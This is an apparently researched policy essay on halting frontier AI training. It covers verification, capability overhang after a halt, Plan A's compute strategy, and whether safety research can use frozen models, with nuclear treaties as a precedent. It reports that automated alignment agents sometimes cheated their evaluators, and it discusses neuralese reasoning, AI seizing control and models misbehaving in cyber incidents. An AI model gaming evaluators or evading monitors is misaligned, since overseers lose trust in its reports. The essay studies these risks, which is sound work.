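OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the newsletter writer thezvi. Apollo can also say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something its employees said. But OpenAI chooses which staff the Apollo team can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

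Access may not be enough if inspectors cannot process what they see. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Treaty inspectors would have more sites to cover and less cooperative hosts.

Disclosure laws can require companies to report on models they keep internal. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make developers send the Commerce Department regular confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies report on capabilities, usage, safeguards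 and governance. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that developers give selected government bodies a system card as soon as they put a highly capable model to internal use. Governments would learn more about declared work under such rules, but covert programmes would ignore them.

Whistleblowers are the most promising source on capability at a hidden site, because researchers there know what the model can do. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, and Fist and colleagues want Congress to protect AI whistleblowers by law. But people in a covert state programme would be exposing the government that enforces such laws, so they would need protection abroad. Mistaken or dishonest informants could also start rumours that push governments to defect. A government could check an informant's claim only if the agreement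 let inspectors enter the site and test the models there.

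## How capability jumps when a halt ends

A two-year halt on training may delay AI by less than two years, because chips, methods, money and data can build up during the halt and developers can use them once it ends. How much of the delay remains depends on the size of this buildup, called an overhang, and how fast developers can use it.

### What builds up

A rule that limits only the size of training runs affects the four sources of overhang differently:

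| Source | Effect of a limit on training runs alone | What would hold it back further |
|---|---|---|
| More and better chips | Slows production somewhat | Limits on chipmaking |
| Better methods | Slows those that need large tests | Restrictions on research |
| Unspent money | Could go either way | Investors expecting the halt to last |
| Better training data | Leaves most of the work untouched | Probably nothing practical |

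Companies would still want chips to run existing models during a halt. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current models are good enough to drive years of economic growth if companies build the data centres to deliver it. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, expects a bigger slowdown in chip progress. Its *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* points out that AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's TPUs. A halt that still allowed inference would remove only the chip demand from training and experiments.

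Researchers could keep improving methods at small scale during a halt. About half of the methods that Barnett (2025) examined could have been developed even under a strict cap on experiments. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek as a developer that was short of hardware and found ways to reach frontier performance without frontier compute. However, Whitfill and colleagues assume that spending on compute also drives progress in methods. Under that assumption, a halt that cut experimental compute would slow progress in methods too.

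Money is the hardest source of a capability jump to predict. Companies would keep earning revenue from existing models, but they might not save it for training. AI Impacts expects a ban to dispel the excitement that brings in investment, even if the ban is meant to be temporary. Venture capital might return quickly afterwards, but researchers who had changed careers would take longer to replace.

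Data work needs few chips, so companies could keep cleaning their data, buying training tasks and recording how customers use their products during a halt. Their data would still improve more slowly than it would without a halt, because better models help produce better data.

### How much of a two-year halt survives

Effective compute, the unit in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, puts chips and methods on one scale. Suppose that without a halt training compute would grow fivefold a year and methods would cut the compute needed threefold a year. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold, and compute's share of the progress is:

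*log 5 / log 15 = 59 per cent*

Suppose a two-year halt freezes both compute and methods, and compute returns to its old trend on the day the halt ends. Developers then recover 59 per cent of the lost time, or about 14 months. About 10 months of delay remain because their methods are still two years old.

Research that leaks during the halt shortens the delay further if the halted developers can use it when they restart. The remaining delay is about five months if methods improve at half their usual pace during the halt, and zero if they improve at their full usual pace.

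Both growth rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess for growth in methods is tenfold, and it reports little recent growth in training compute. The table shows the delay left after a two-year halt under other assumptions.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from methods | Compute's share of progress | Delay left if methods froze | Delay left if methods kept half their pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
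| 5× | 1.5× | 80% | 5 months | 2 months |
| 5× | 3× | 59% | 10 months | 5 months |
| 3× | 3× | 50% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 5× | 10× | 41% | 14 months | 7 months |
| 2× | 10× | 23% | 18 months | 9 months |

If methods now matter more than compute, a halt that also stopped research would preserve more of its delay than the original example suggests. A halt that limited only large training runs would preserve less, because work on methods could largely continue.

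The example also assumes that developers can pay for a much larger run as soon as the halt ends. The cost of frontier training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year, so two years of growth would multiply it by 12. If compute grew fivefold a year over the same period, most of the increase came from higher spending and only a small part from cheaper computing. A company that restarted with its old budget could afford a run only about twice as large as its last one. That would recover three months of the delay instead of 14, leaving almost 21 months.

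Methods could also catch up after the halt ends. In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, methods depend on the total research done so far, and research inputs have been tripling every year. If inputs returned to their trend at once, with an elasticity of 0.5, the remaining 0.8 years of delay would shrink to about 0.4 after one year and 0.2 after two. To do that, companies would need nine times as many researchers and nine times as much experimental compute on the day they restarted as before the halt. If inputs resumed at their old level and grew from there, the 0.8-year delay would last.

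### Whether developers could return to the old trend

AI Impacts' 2023 essay *Cruxes for overhang* considers whether progress after a halt would resume at its old rate or catch up with its old trend. If progress resumes at the old rate, a leading laboratory that stops for a year permanently loses a year of its lead, but if it can catch up, it regains its position after the halt ends. AI Impacts thinks the answer is somewhere in between but does not claim to know where.

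The size of the jump depends heavily on how much a laboratory can scale up training in one step. AI Impacts asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had done a training run of the same size in 2018, and what would stop a laboratory from doing a run far larger than any before it. Lack of experience could be one obstacle, since doing a run of 10^27 FLOP should make a run of 10^28 go better a year later.

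In the worked example, compute has to rise 25-fold to return to its trend. If the first run after the halt could be only ten times as large as the last one before it, developers would recover ten months of progress at first, leaving 14 months of delay. Training also takes time. If Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is typical, the first new frontier model would appear four to six months after the restart, even if the chips were ready.

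A halt might also end gradually, or never end. AI Impacts notes that overhang does not matter if a limit stays in place and nobody can evade it, because developers can never use that overhang. A limit might end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a shock such as a rival's breakthrough.

AI progress is less likely to recover fully after a halt, according to AI Impacts, because the halt interrupts feedback between progress and its inputs. Better models speed up research, earn revenue, and attract investors and staff. This feedback is stronger now than in 2023 because AI systems do much more of the research, but that also means it would resume strongly when a halt ends. In Gan's model, the leader finishes so quickly after a three-year wait only because the model assumes that chip production never slows, which AI Impacts doubts.

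### What happened with other technologies

AI Impacts looked for a similar jump in other technologies by examining several hundred graphs of progress, mainly from a database of production costs and its own studies of sudden technological advances. It sought cases where an outside event had interrupted a clear trend, an important input had kept improving, and the technology had then quickly returned to its old trend.

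The closest case was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress did not resume until 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other work but also produced the jet engine, which private buyers could not easily obtain until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and records rose very quickly for two years but never quite reached the old trend. Another pause followed.

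Other cases looked similar but had different causes. Optical cable capacity stalled and then jumped back to trend because the next generation of cable needed three technical changes at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as designers exhausted one design and found another. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, which discusses the same research, says the US navy's growth between the world wars might look somewhat like overhang, but the underlying causes seem different.

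AI Impacts also looked at bans. It found no usable data on costs for Prohibition, but Americans drank less alcohol afterward than before, which does not suggest that legal producers returned with much cheaper drink. Safety rules made American nuclear plants far more expensive from the late 1960s. Supporters of nuclear power say looser rules could bring costs back to their 1960s level, but they do not claim costs would fall to where the earlier downward trend would have taken them by now.

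AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause, if the pause ended at all. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with other rules. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists replaced the ban with strict guidelines the following year, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban.

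This evidence is only moderately reassuring. Few of the graphs include an interruption from outside, so the search tested the idea in only a few cases. A reader of AI Impacts also objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record fits this objection, since jet engines kept improving because record-breaking cars were a negligible part of their market. AI training is a much larger part of the chip market, but if inference kept demand high, chips would also keep improving without demand from training.

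### Whether a jump makes a halt useless or harmful

People who worry about overhang sometimes conflate two objections to a halt. One is that developers recover most of the lost time, so the halt achieves little. The other is that the halt makes the world less safe, because capability advances faster once it ends. In its essay, AI Impacts considers the second objection separately, asking how much better it is to have two years of progress over two years than no progress followed by two years' worth at once.

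AI Impacts thinks fast progress is worst just before AI reaches very dangerous capabilities, because that is when safety researchers have the most powerful models to study and governments have the clearest idea of what is coming. A halt could therefore do harm if the jump when it ends skips that stage. Whether the jump skips it would depend on how far away the dangerous capabilities were when the halt began.

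In the worked example, a two-year halt ends with a jump equal to 14 months of progress. The table shows the result for capabilities at different distances, assuming that progress then resumes at its old rate.

| Ordinary progress needed when the halt begins | Arrival without a halt | Arrival with a two-year halt | Delay | Time taken by the last six months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Month 6 | Month 24 | 18 months | None |
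| 12 months | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months | None |
| 18 months | Month 18 | Month 28 | 10 months | 4 months |
| 36 months | Month 36 | Month 46 | 10 months | 6 months |

The halt delays the capability by at least ten months in every case, so the jump afterward never makes the halt useless. The objection about speed applies fully only when the dangerous capability is less than about 14 months away when the halt starts. In those cases the halt also gives safety researchers the most extra time, but they have only the models they already had and see none of the intermediate ones. For a capability three years away, the last stretch of progress takes as long as it would have without the halt.

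If researchers can make progress with existing models, the jump is worth accepting in exchange for 12 or 18 months, but if they mainly learn from each new generation of models, there is good reason to prefer a slowdown. The last row is less reassuring if AI systems do most of the research after the restart, because the chips that built up during the halt would then also speed up later progress.

### How leakage makes a restart more hurried

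A leaky halt can end with the most compute on one side and the best methods on the other. Suppose better methods usually cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, and a country outside a two-year halt improves its methods at half that pace. When the halt ends, that country needs only a third as much compute as the halted side to reach the same capability. American laboratories with their present sixteenfold advantage in compute could still train a stronger model, but only if they quickly put their chips into very large runs, and a careful restart would give up their remaining advantage.

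The outsider has a similar reason to hurry. It knows that the halted side has more chips than when it stopped, and that its own better methods will matter less once those chips are used for training. Each side would therefore expect the other to move quickly and could reasonably fear being slower. AI Impacts also thinks a foreign breakthrough could make a government suddenly repeal a limit, so leakage makes an abrupt end more likely as well as more dangerous.

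A small covert programme would usually contribute much less, but the halted side could not test the programme's models and might resume training as if the programme were far ahead. In that case, most of the harm from leakage would come from suspicion.

Open leakage has one benefit. If a foreign company keeps releasing models, safety researchers can study some of the intermediate generations that the halt would otherwise have skipped. They cannot study a secret programme's models, so the same amount of progress made in secret leaves the world less prepared for the jump.

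### Designs that shrink the jump

The simplest way to avoid a sudden jump is to raise the limit in steps. AI Impacts recommends thinking in advance about what follows a limit, and suggests either a gradually rising ceiling on compute or safety tests for each training run. In the worked example, if the ceiling rises tenfold each year after the halt while the old trend rises fivefold, developers return to the trend after 4.6 years, and progress until then is about 26 per cent faster than normal. If the ceiling rises 25-fold each year, they return to it in two years, and progress is about 59 per cent faster.

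A gradually rising ceiling on training compute works only if every serious competitor observes it. It also doesn't prevent sudden gains from better training methods, unless governments restrict research or lower the ceiling to offset those gains. If a rival had already passed the frozen frontier, the halted side would be least willing to restart slowly, even though that is when it would most need to.

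The hardwired pause instead stops the stock of training chips from growing. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that inference-only chips would restrict certain operations that training needs, so neither people nor AI systems could practically use them to train a successor. The authors accept that the new chips would take time to produce and that governments would have to monitor existing training chips in the meantime.

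When such a pause ended, developers would have few training chips to restart with, but the factories could switch back to making them. If the factories kept the capacity that tripled the world's AI compute in 2025, they could probably rebuild a large stock of training chips within a year or two. That delay would give governments far more warning than if companies reassigned chips they already had.

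The hardwired pause does less to limit improvements in training methods. If researchers working at small scale cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.5 each year, they would cut it about 58-fold over ten years. At a factor of three each year, they would cut it about 59,000-fold. The lower rate is more plausible because many of the new methods might fail at full scale, and researchers would have no training chips to test them on. Even the lower rate would produce a considerable jump in capability once training chips returned.

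MIRI's draft agreement would move existing chips into monitored facilities and restrict research. Moving the chips makes cheating harder but does not reduce the number of chips, so their owners could use them for training almost at once if the agreement collapsed. The research restrictions would limit the overhang in methods to the extent that governments could enforce them. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the training limits after the agreement takes effect, so the halt could end gradually. They also intend the halt to last until researchers have solved the main alignment problems, so overhang would matter mainly if the agreement failed early.

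### Plan A and the "dry tinder" objection

AI Futures Project's Plan A takes the opposite approach, letting compute grow while governments hold back new methods. In its scenario, AI would have fully automated AI research in 2030 without the deal. One advantage of this approach is that covert programmes cannot copy chips. Davidson also sees a safety benefit in making models more capable by making them larger. Developers can read a large model's written reasoning, while a smaller model built with more advanced methods might reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people cannot read.

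In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson objects that the plan lets compute build up that would speed up the event it is meant to prevent, an intelligence explosion in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. On his reading of the group's figures, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times as fast, which corresponds to a research elasticity of about 0.7. The table shows how long an explosion that would have taken a year without this compute growth would take if the deal broke down, at that elasticity and at two lower ones.

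| When the deal breaks down | Growth in compute | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100× | 3 months | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000× | 3 weeks | 4 days | 14 hours |

The shortest times are doubtful. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some work, such as an experiment that needs a week to show a result, takes a fixed amount of time however much compute a developer has. AI systems might find ways around many such delays, but to compress a year into a day they would have to get around nearly all of them immediately.

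Companies in Plan A would publish even the methods that an international body judged too dangerous to use, and Davidson also worries that anyone who broke the deal could apply all of these at once. Each year, more companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, giving each of them more reason to fear that another would start first.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Davidson says that if an explosion is coming anyway and is almost certain to kill everyone, a faster one cannot be much worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, Plan A could create a new danger.

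Plan A's main answer is mutually assured compute destruction, which goes beyond switching off chips remotely by placing American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival government could destroy them. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi counts this as an answer to the dry tinder problem. He also reports that Plan A rejects a full shutdown because it is expected to be unstable and hard to win support for.

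Davidson doubts that the threat would work. A violation might go unnoticed for days, by which time an explosion could be over or the violator could have copied its models elsewhere. He is most concerned that governments would not carry out the threat. A country that punished a violator would lose its own data centres in return, so the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here deter enforcement. The two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and so most of their economies, to prevent rapid rebuilding.

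China would have a particular reason to hold back from ordering the destruction. In the scenario, it has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal, and if both sides destroyed everything else, China would have only about a tenth as much compute as the United States. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval, though governments would then be trusting AI with the use of force.

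He would instead ban new chip factories and further growth in compute, and improve methods slowly. Because methods would leak to covert programmes more easily than chips, he would favour methods that work only at large scale, and design legitimate chips and software to work efficiently only with each other. He is not sure this is safer overall, but governments could add chips later, whereas changing course from Plan A would mean destroying valuable data centres. Larsen (2026), who co-wrote Plan A, accepts in a list of further research, also titled *Plan A*, that a version limiting compute would address the problem and might be easier to enforce.

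*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends the growth in compute, as long as governments prepare in advance for the deal to fail. It also rates a breakdown of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than covert programmes. If that ranking is right, it supports Davidson's alternative, because letting compute grow protects against covert programmes but makes a breakdown more dangerous.

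## What safety work the extra time allows

A halt lowers risk only if people spend the added months on work that makes later AI systems safer and the developers of those systems apply it. Joe Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety research takes time even when AI systems do most of it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He thinks opponents of restraint often avoid asking what they would do if humanity could survive only by slowing down, and he reads their position as accepting that everyone dies in that case.

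### What the time is for

Supporters of a halt would use the time mainly for research on alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), protecting model weights from theft, developing tools to verify agreements, and creating new laws and institutions.

Estimates of how much time alignment needs differ widely because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could help greatly, while MIRI's draft agreement allows for decades. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ranks plans by how much political support they need. He estimates that strong international cooperation would give safety researchers about ten years, action by the US government one to three years, and a leading company acting alone only its own lead of two to nine months. These figures describe how much time each level of political support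 might provide, and alignment could need more or less.

Verification tools have firmer estimates because engineers can break the work into steps. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips on site immediately, if governments let them in. A secure processor beside an existing AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory for checking, or control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to chips already in use. With only minor changes to existing equipment, governments could also limit data flow in and out of small groups of chips, so that each group could run a finished model but not join in large-scale training.

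Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent methods of verifying compliance. One uses security features inside chips, and two use monitoring devices attached to chips. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Governments could use these three with little preparation, but states could probably defeat the chip-based methods until researchers solve several hard engineering problems. Verifying a halt that began soon would therefore depend mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

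So far this research has been short of money as well as time. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, grants for research on secure processors of this kind totaled $4.1 million in 2024, and most of the specific problems on its list had received little or no work as of early 2025. Anthropic pays SpaceX about the same amount for two and a half hours of computing. Scher and Thiergart published their two-year estimate in November 2024, so a well-funded project begun then could have had a tested device by the end of 2026.

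Governments and companies could build these tools and protect weights from theft before any halt, because neither task requires stronger models. Scher and Thiergart also want work on protecting weights to start early. A halt would add time to finish both tasks, but it would be a poor reason to postpone them.

Laws and institutions have taken one to several years to develop. Scientists needed a year to replace the 1974 DNA moratorium with guidelines, and Chinese regulators have spent four years on their model registration system. Carlsmith wants AI companies to prove their systems safe in at least as much detail as is required for nuclear plants and airliners, with approval from a neutral third party. Regulators could write that rule quickly, but they could not apply it until researchers knew what would count as a convincing proof.

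### Whether researchers can learn enough from frozen models

In a 2023 essay, Belrose made the best-known argument that a pause would damage alignment research. Researchers improve a method by trying it on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. She thought a pause would disrupt this process by confining them to models no stronger than GPT-4. As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study and mostly worked on theory. She thought much of that theory had turned out to be useless or misleading.

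That comparison is weaker for a halt that begins now. Researchers before 2020 had nothing to experiment on, whereas researchers during a halt today would have models far stronger than GPT-4 and full access to their internal workings. The models would also stay the same for years, so researchers could finish studying one before its successor replaced it.

Developers still have a good deal to learn about the models they already have. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It admitted that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment that severe, and it could not find a single root cause. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without breaking the rules, and neither the assessment nor these tests needed a new model.

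Another finding in the same assessment fits Belrose's view better. A fault Anthropic calls biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models, and Anthropic suspects that changes to its training were responsible. During a halt, a company could test such a change on an existing model only if the rules allowed further training of that model.

Researchers can also use present models to imitate some future problems. People will eventually have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so experimenters train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tests whether AI systems could do this kind of research themselves, and reports that Anthropic's agents outperformed human researchers on the problem. Existing models already differ enough in ability for such experiments, but the results cannot show whether a system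 far beyond human ability would behave the same way.

Belrose's argument is strongest for failures that may appear only in more capable models, because researchers cannot correct them before those models exist. Whether this matters more than the unfinished work on today's models depends on how different the next generations are.

### What automated researchers have achieved

The best evidence on how much can be done with existing models comes from an experiment published in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to correct in small open models, including deception, privacy breaches and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

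Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model on one H200 chip, and received scores from a separate evaluator. It could then revise its method or build on the other agents' results. A monitor rejected methods that used test questions or copied good behaviour from a stronger model.

The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, they also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

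Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers addressed, after an average of about six hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which exaggerates it somewhat.

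They then tried a harder case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65 per cent on a set of automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capabilities index, or about two months of progress at the recent rate. The experiment shows that a model can help align its near successor, but it provides little evidence about aligning one several generations ahead.

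A limit on compute alone would hardly affect this work. Training all 1,601 methods the agents tried took about 800 chip-hours, not counting the compute that ran the agents. That is 0.3 per cent of what MIRI's draft would allow for a single run. Restrictions on research could do more harm, because a better way to train a model to be honest is also a training method, so the restrictions might cover it. Belrose expected governments to vet safety research for its effect on capability, and thought the vetting would slow it as drug regulators slow medical research. Carlsmith sees the same difficulty. A complete shutdown avoids the need to separate permitted from forbidden research, but it can also stop the safety work that the halt was meant to make time for.

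The experiment also depended on Opus 4.8 being a capable researcher. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have left safety researchers without that help. This supports Belrose's claim that progress in AI helps alignment, though it doesn't show that researchers need even stronger models now.

Chen and colleagues list several reasons for caution:

- **They chose failures that are easy to measure.** Public tests already existed for all ten. New or rare failures may have no test, and agents cannot improve a score that nobody can calculate.
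- **The methods may have made the models less useful.** Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and the check for lost ability would have missed a fall of about 10 points.
- **The improvements may not last.** Nobody tested whether they survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
- **The agents sometimes cheated.** A monitor caught 39 attempts among the 1,601 methods. Most were repeat runs in the hope of a lucky score, and none produced a reported result, but a more determined cheater might be harder to catch.

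Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. Researchers would need many such long runs to study these failures. If Chen and colleagues are right, adding researchers can make up for only some of the missing time, which strengthens the case for a delay.

### How models turn a year of research into lower risk

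Gan's estimate that a year of ordinary safety research multiplies later danger by 0.36 is based on a judgement about regulation, not a measurement. AI Futures Project judged that strict regulation, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would have the same effect and worked out how fast researchers would have to learn for that to happen.

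The calculation uses cumulative hazard, the total danger added up over the period. If this total is *H*, the chance of catastrophe is:

*P = 1 − e^(−H)*

A 75 per cent chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.39 and a 40 per cent chance to 0.51. The year of research must therefore cut the danger to about 0.37 times its old level, or 0.36 times after allowing for some risk during the pause.

Gan's equations allow stronger models to make safety research more productive, but the calibration holds that productivity constant. It therefore assumes that researchers learn as much from a year on frozen models as from a year on new ones, which Belrose disputes. The table shows what happens if researchers learn more slowly during a halt. It starts from a 75 per cent risk and leaves out rivals and any danger during the halt.

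| Speed of learning, compared with Gan's | Danger left after one year | Risk after a one-year halt | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.36 | 39% | 16% | 1% |
| Half | 0.60 | 56% | 39% | 10% |
| A fifth | 0.81 | 68% | 60% | 39% |
| A tenth | 0.90 | 71% | 68% | 56% |

At a fifth of Gan's rate, a one-year halt lowers the risk by only seven percentage points, and it takes five years to lower the risk as much as one year does at Gan's rate. If the risk started at 25 per cent instead, the lower of Gan's two cases, a one-year halt would reduce it to 10 per cent at Gan's rate and to 21 per cent at a fifth of that rate.

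The halt's side effects can also cancel a weak effect more easily. Suppose that, because of the halt, a less careful developer builds the dangerous system but uses all the new safety research. At Gan's rate, that developer would have to be 2.8 times as dangerous as the original one to cancel the benefit of a year. At a fifth of that rate, 1.2 times as dangerous would be enough.

Moving chips to safety work speeds up learning by much less than the increase in compute. In Gan's model, half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the compute spent on safety. A company that moved all its research chips to safety would have 11 times as much compute for it but would learn only 2.2 times as fast. Chips may help more than this if they can run automated researchers, at least on failures that a test can score.

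### Whether to halt early or late

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used the term "surgical pause" for a halt saved until just before AI becomes dangerous. Researchers would then have the most capable models to study, and the leading country would use its whole lead when the extra time would help most. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West would stop for just under two years.

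This plan requires developers to know how close the danger is and how long their lead is. Supporters of a surgical pause accept that developers might know neither, and advise caution about both. Anthropic's failure to foresee its own models' misbehaviour suggests that developers could miss the right moment to pause.

If a halt starts early, developers who evade it have further to go to reach a given capability. At a research elasticity of 0.5, the covert programme in the AI 2040 scenario would need ten years to make six months of ordinary progress, and 20 months to make one month's. If automation made AI research ten times as productive, as Gan assumes for the most advanced models, those times would fall from ten years to one and from 20 months to two.

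Whether it is better to start a halt early or wait for newer models depends on what ends the halt. If it ends when leakers reach dangerous capability, a halt that starts six months short of that capability, at the normal pace of progress, lasts six times as long as one that starts a month short. Waiting would then be better only if models five months newer made safety research more than six times as productive, which seems unlikely. But if governments would tolerate only a one-year halt, and no leaker could reach dangerous capability within that year, starting early would not lengthen the halt, and researchers would have weaker models to work with.

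In Gan's simulations, the best time for the leader to pause depends on how long the modelled period before AI surpasses human scientists would last at full speed. The leader does best to pause at once if that period would last 18 months, as in the main version, but almost 15 months in if it would last 36. The simulations leave out the benefit of having better models to study, so the best time could be later still.

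Pausing late also carries risk. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers a company that pauses only once its AI systems are capable enough to take over the work from people. The company would probably run a substantial risk that the AI seized control before then. If the only time available for a pause comes from the company's own lead, the roadmap still favours accepting some of this risk, because doing so leaves more time to make the handover safe. An enforceable international halt would provide more time, so there would be less reason to take this risk.

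### Whether the leakers would use the findings

Carlsmith points out that a developer that leaves the race can keep publishing safety research for the developers still in it, but he thinks this only partly offsets the risk those developers create.

Some of the new methods would be easy to share. Anthropic published the software behind its automated researchers so that other developers could align their own models. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) did the same in *A3* with an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help. The methods also seem to work on Chinese models. In a week-long run, Chen and colleagues' agents reduced all ten failures together in a Zhipu model and in a much larger Alibaba one. A developer would still need a capable model of its own to act as the researcher.

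Leakers might still ignore the findings. If applying them makes a model follow instructions less well, the model becomes harder to sell, and a developer in a hurry may not accept that. Sharing the research also has risks. Belrose argued that alignment and capability are almost inseparable, citing the technique that turned hard-to-control language models into useful assistants. A published safety method could therefore make a rival's models more useful as well as safer, and a developer who thinks alignment has become easier may take larger risks.

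An agreement could require both countries to do the safety work. In Gan's slower scenario, a three-year mutual halt leaves a 10.3 per cent chance of catastrophe. The follower, which learns about safety more slowly, accounts for 8.9 percentage points of that. If both countries commit to the same safety research, the chance falls to 1.5 per cent. Gan suggests that the inspections that verify the halt could also cover the safety programme, possibly at little extra cost.

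No such commitment would bind a state outside the agreement or a covert programme. Their developers would choose whether to use published research, and a programme short of chips would have a reason to skip methods that need a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues' methods took only half an hour on one chip for a small model, so compute alone may not be a serious obstacle to the simplest safety measures.

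## What earlier partial restrictions achieved

The estimates of delay so far come mostly from models whose main inputs nobody has measured. But governments and scientists have restricted dangerous technologies before, and those restrictions leaked in similar ways. Some states refused to join, some cheated, and some researchers kept working just outside what the rules covered.

### Nuclear weapons

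The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let the five states that openly had nuclear weapons keep them. Every other member promised never to build any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1963, President Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. By then there were at most seven, and there are nine now.

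Kennedy was warning about what might happen if talks on a nuclear test ban failed, so his forecast probably exaggerates what the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented. About 30 states have at some time explored building a bomb, and ten of them built one. One of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its weapons before it joined the treaty in 1991.

The treaty's first gap was the states outside it. Four of them have nuclear weapons, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003.

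Some members also cheated. Early inspections concentrated on declared sites, so they repeatedly missed hidden ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, and the full extent of its programme emerged only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Taiwan's programme ended in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, two months after Western agencies intercepted a ship bringing it centrifuge parts.

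Baker finds that every programme these early inspections missed came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. After Iraq, governments made it much easier for inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger rules, but also knows of only a few serious attempts to cheat.

Researchers disagree about how much the treaty itself achieved, because states with no interest in nuclear weapons find it easiest to join. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to pursue a bomb. Nicholas Miller gives much of the credit to American sanctions in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), arguing that since the late 1970s the threat of them has kept states that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes. The two explanations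 are compatible, and both suggest that a treaty works better when a powerful state punishes those who break it.

North Korea froze its plutonium production in 1994 under an agreement with the United States. The agreement collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of working secretly on enriched uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods it still had in storage, and tested its first bomb in October 2006, less than four years after the freeze ended. The freeze probably delayed the plutonium route by up to eight years, but the stored rods were an overhang that made the restart much faster.

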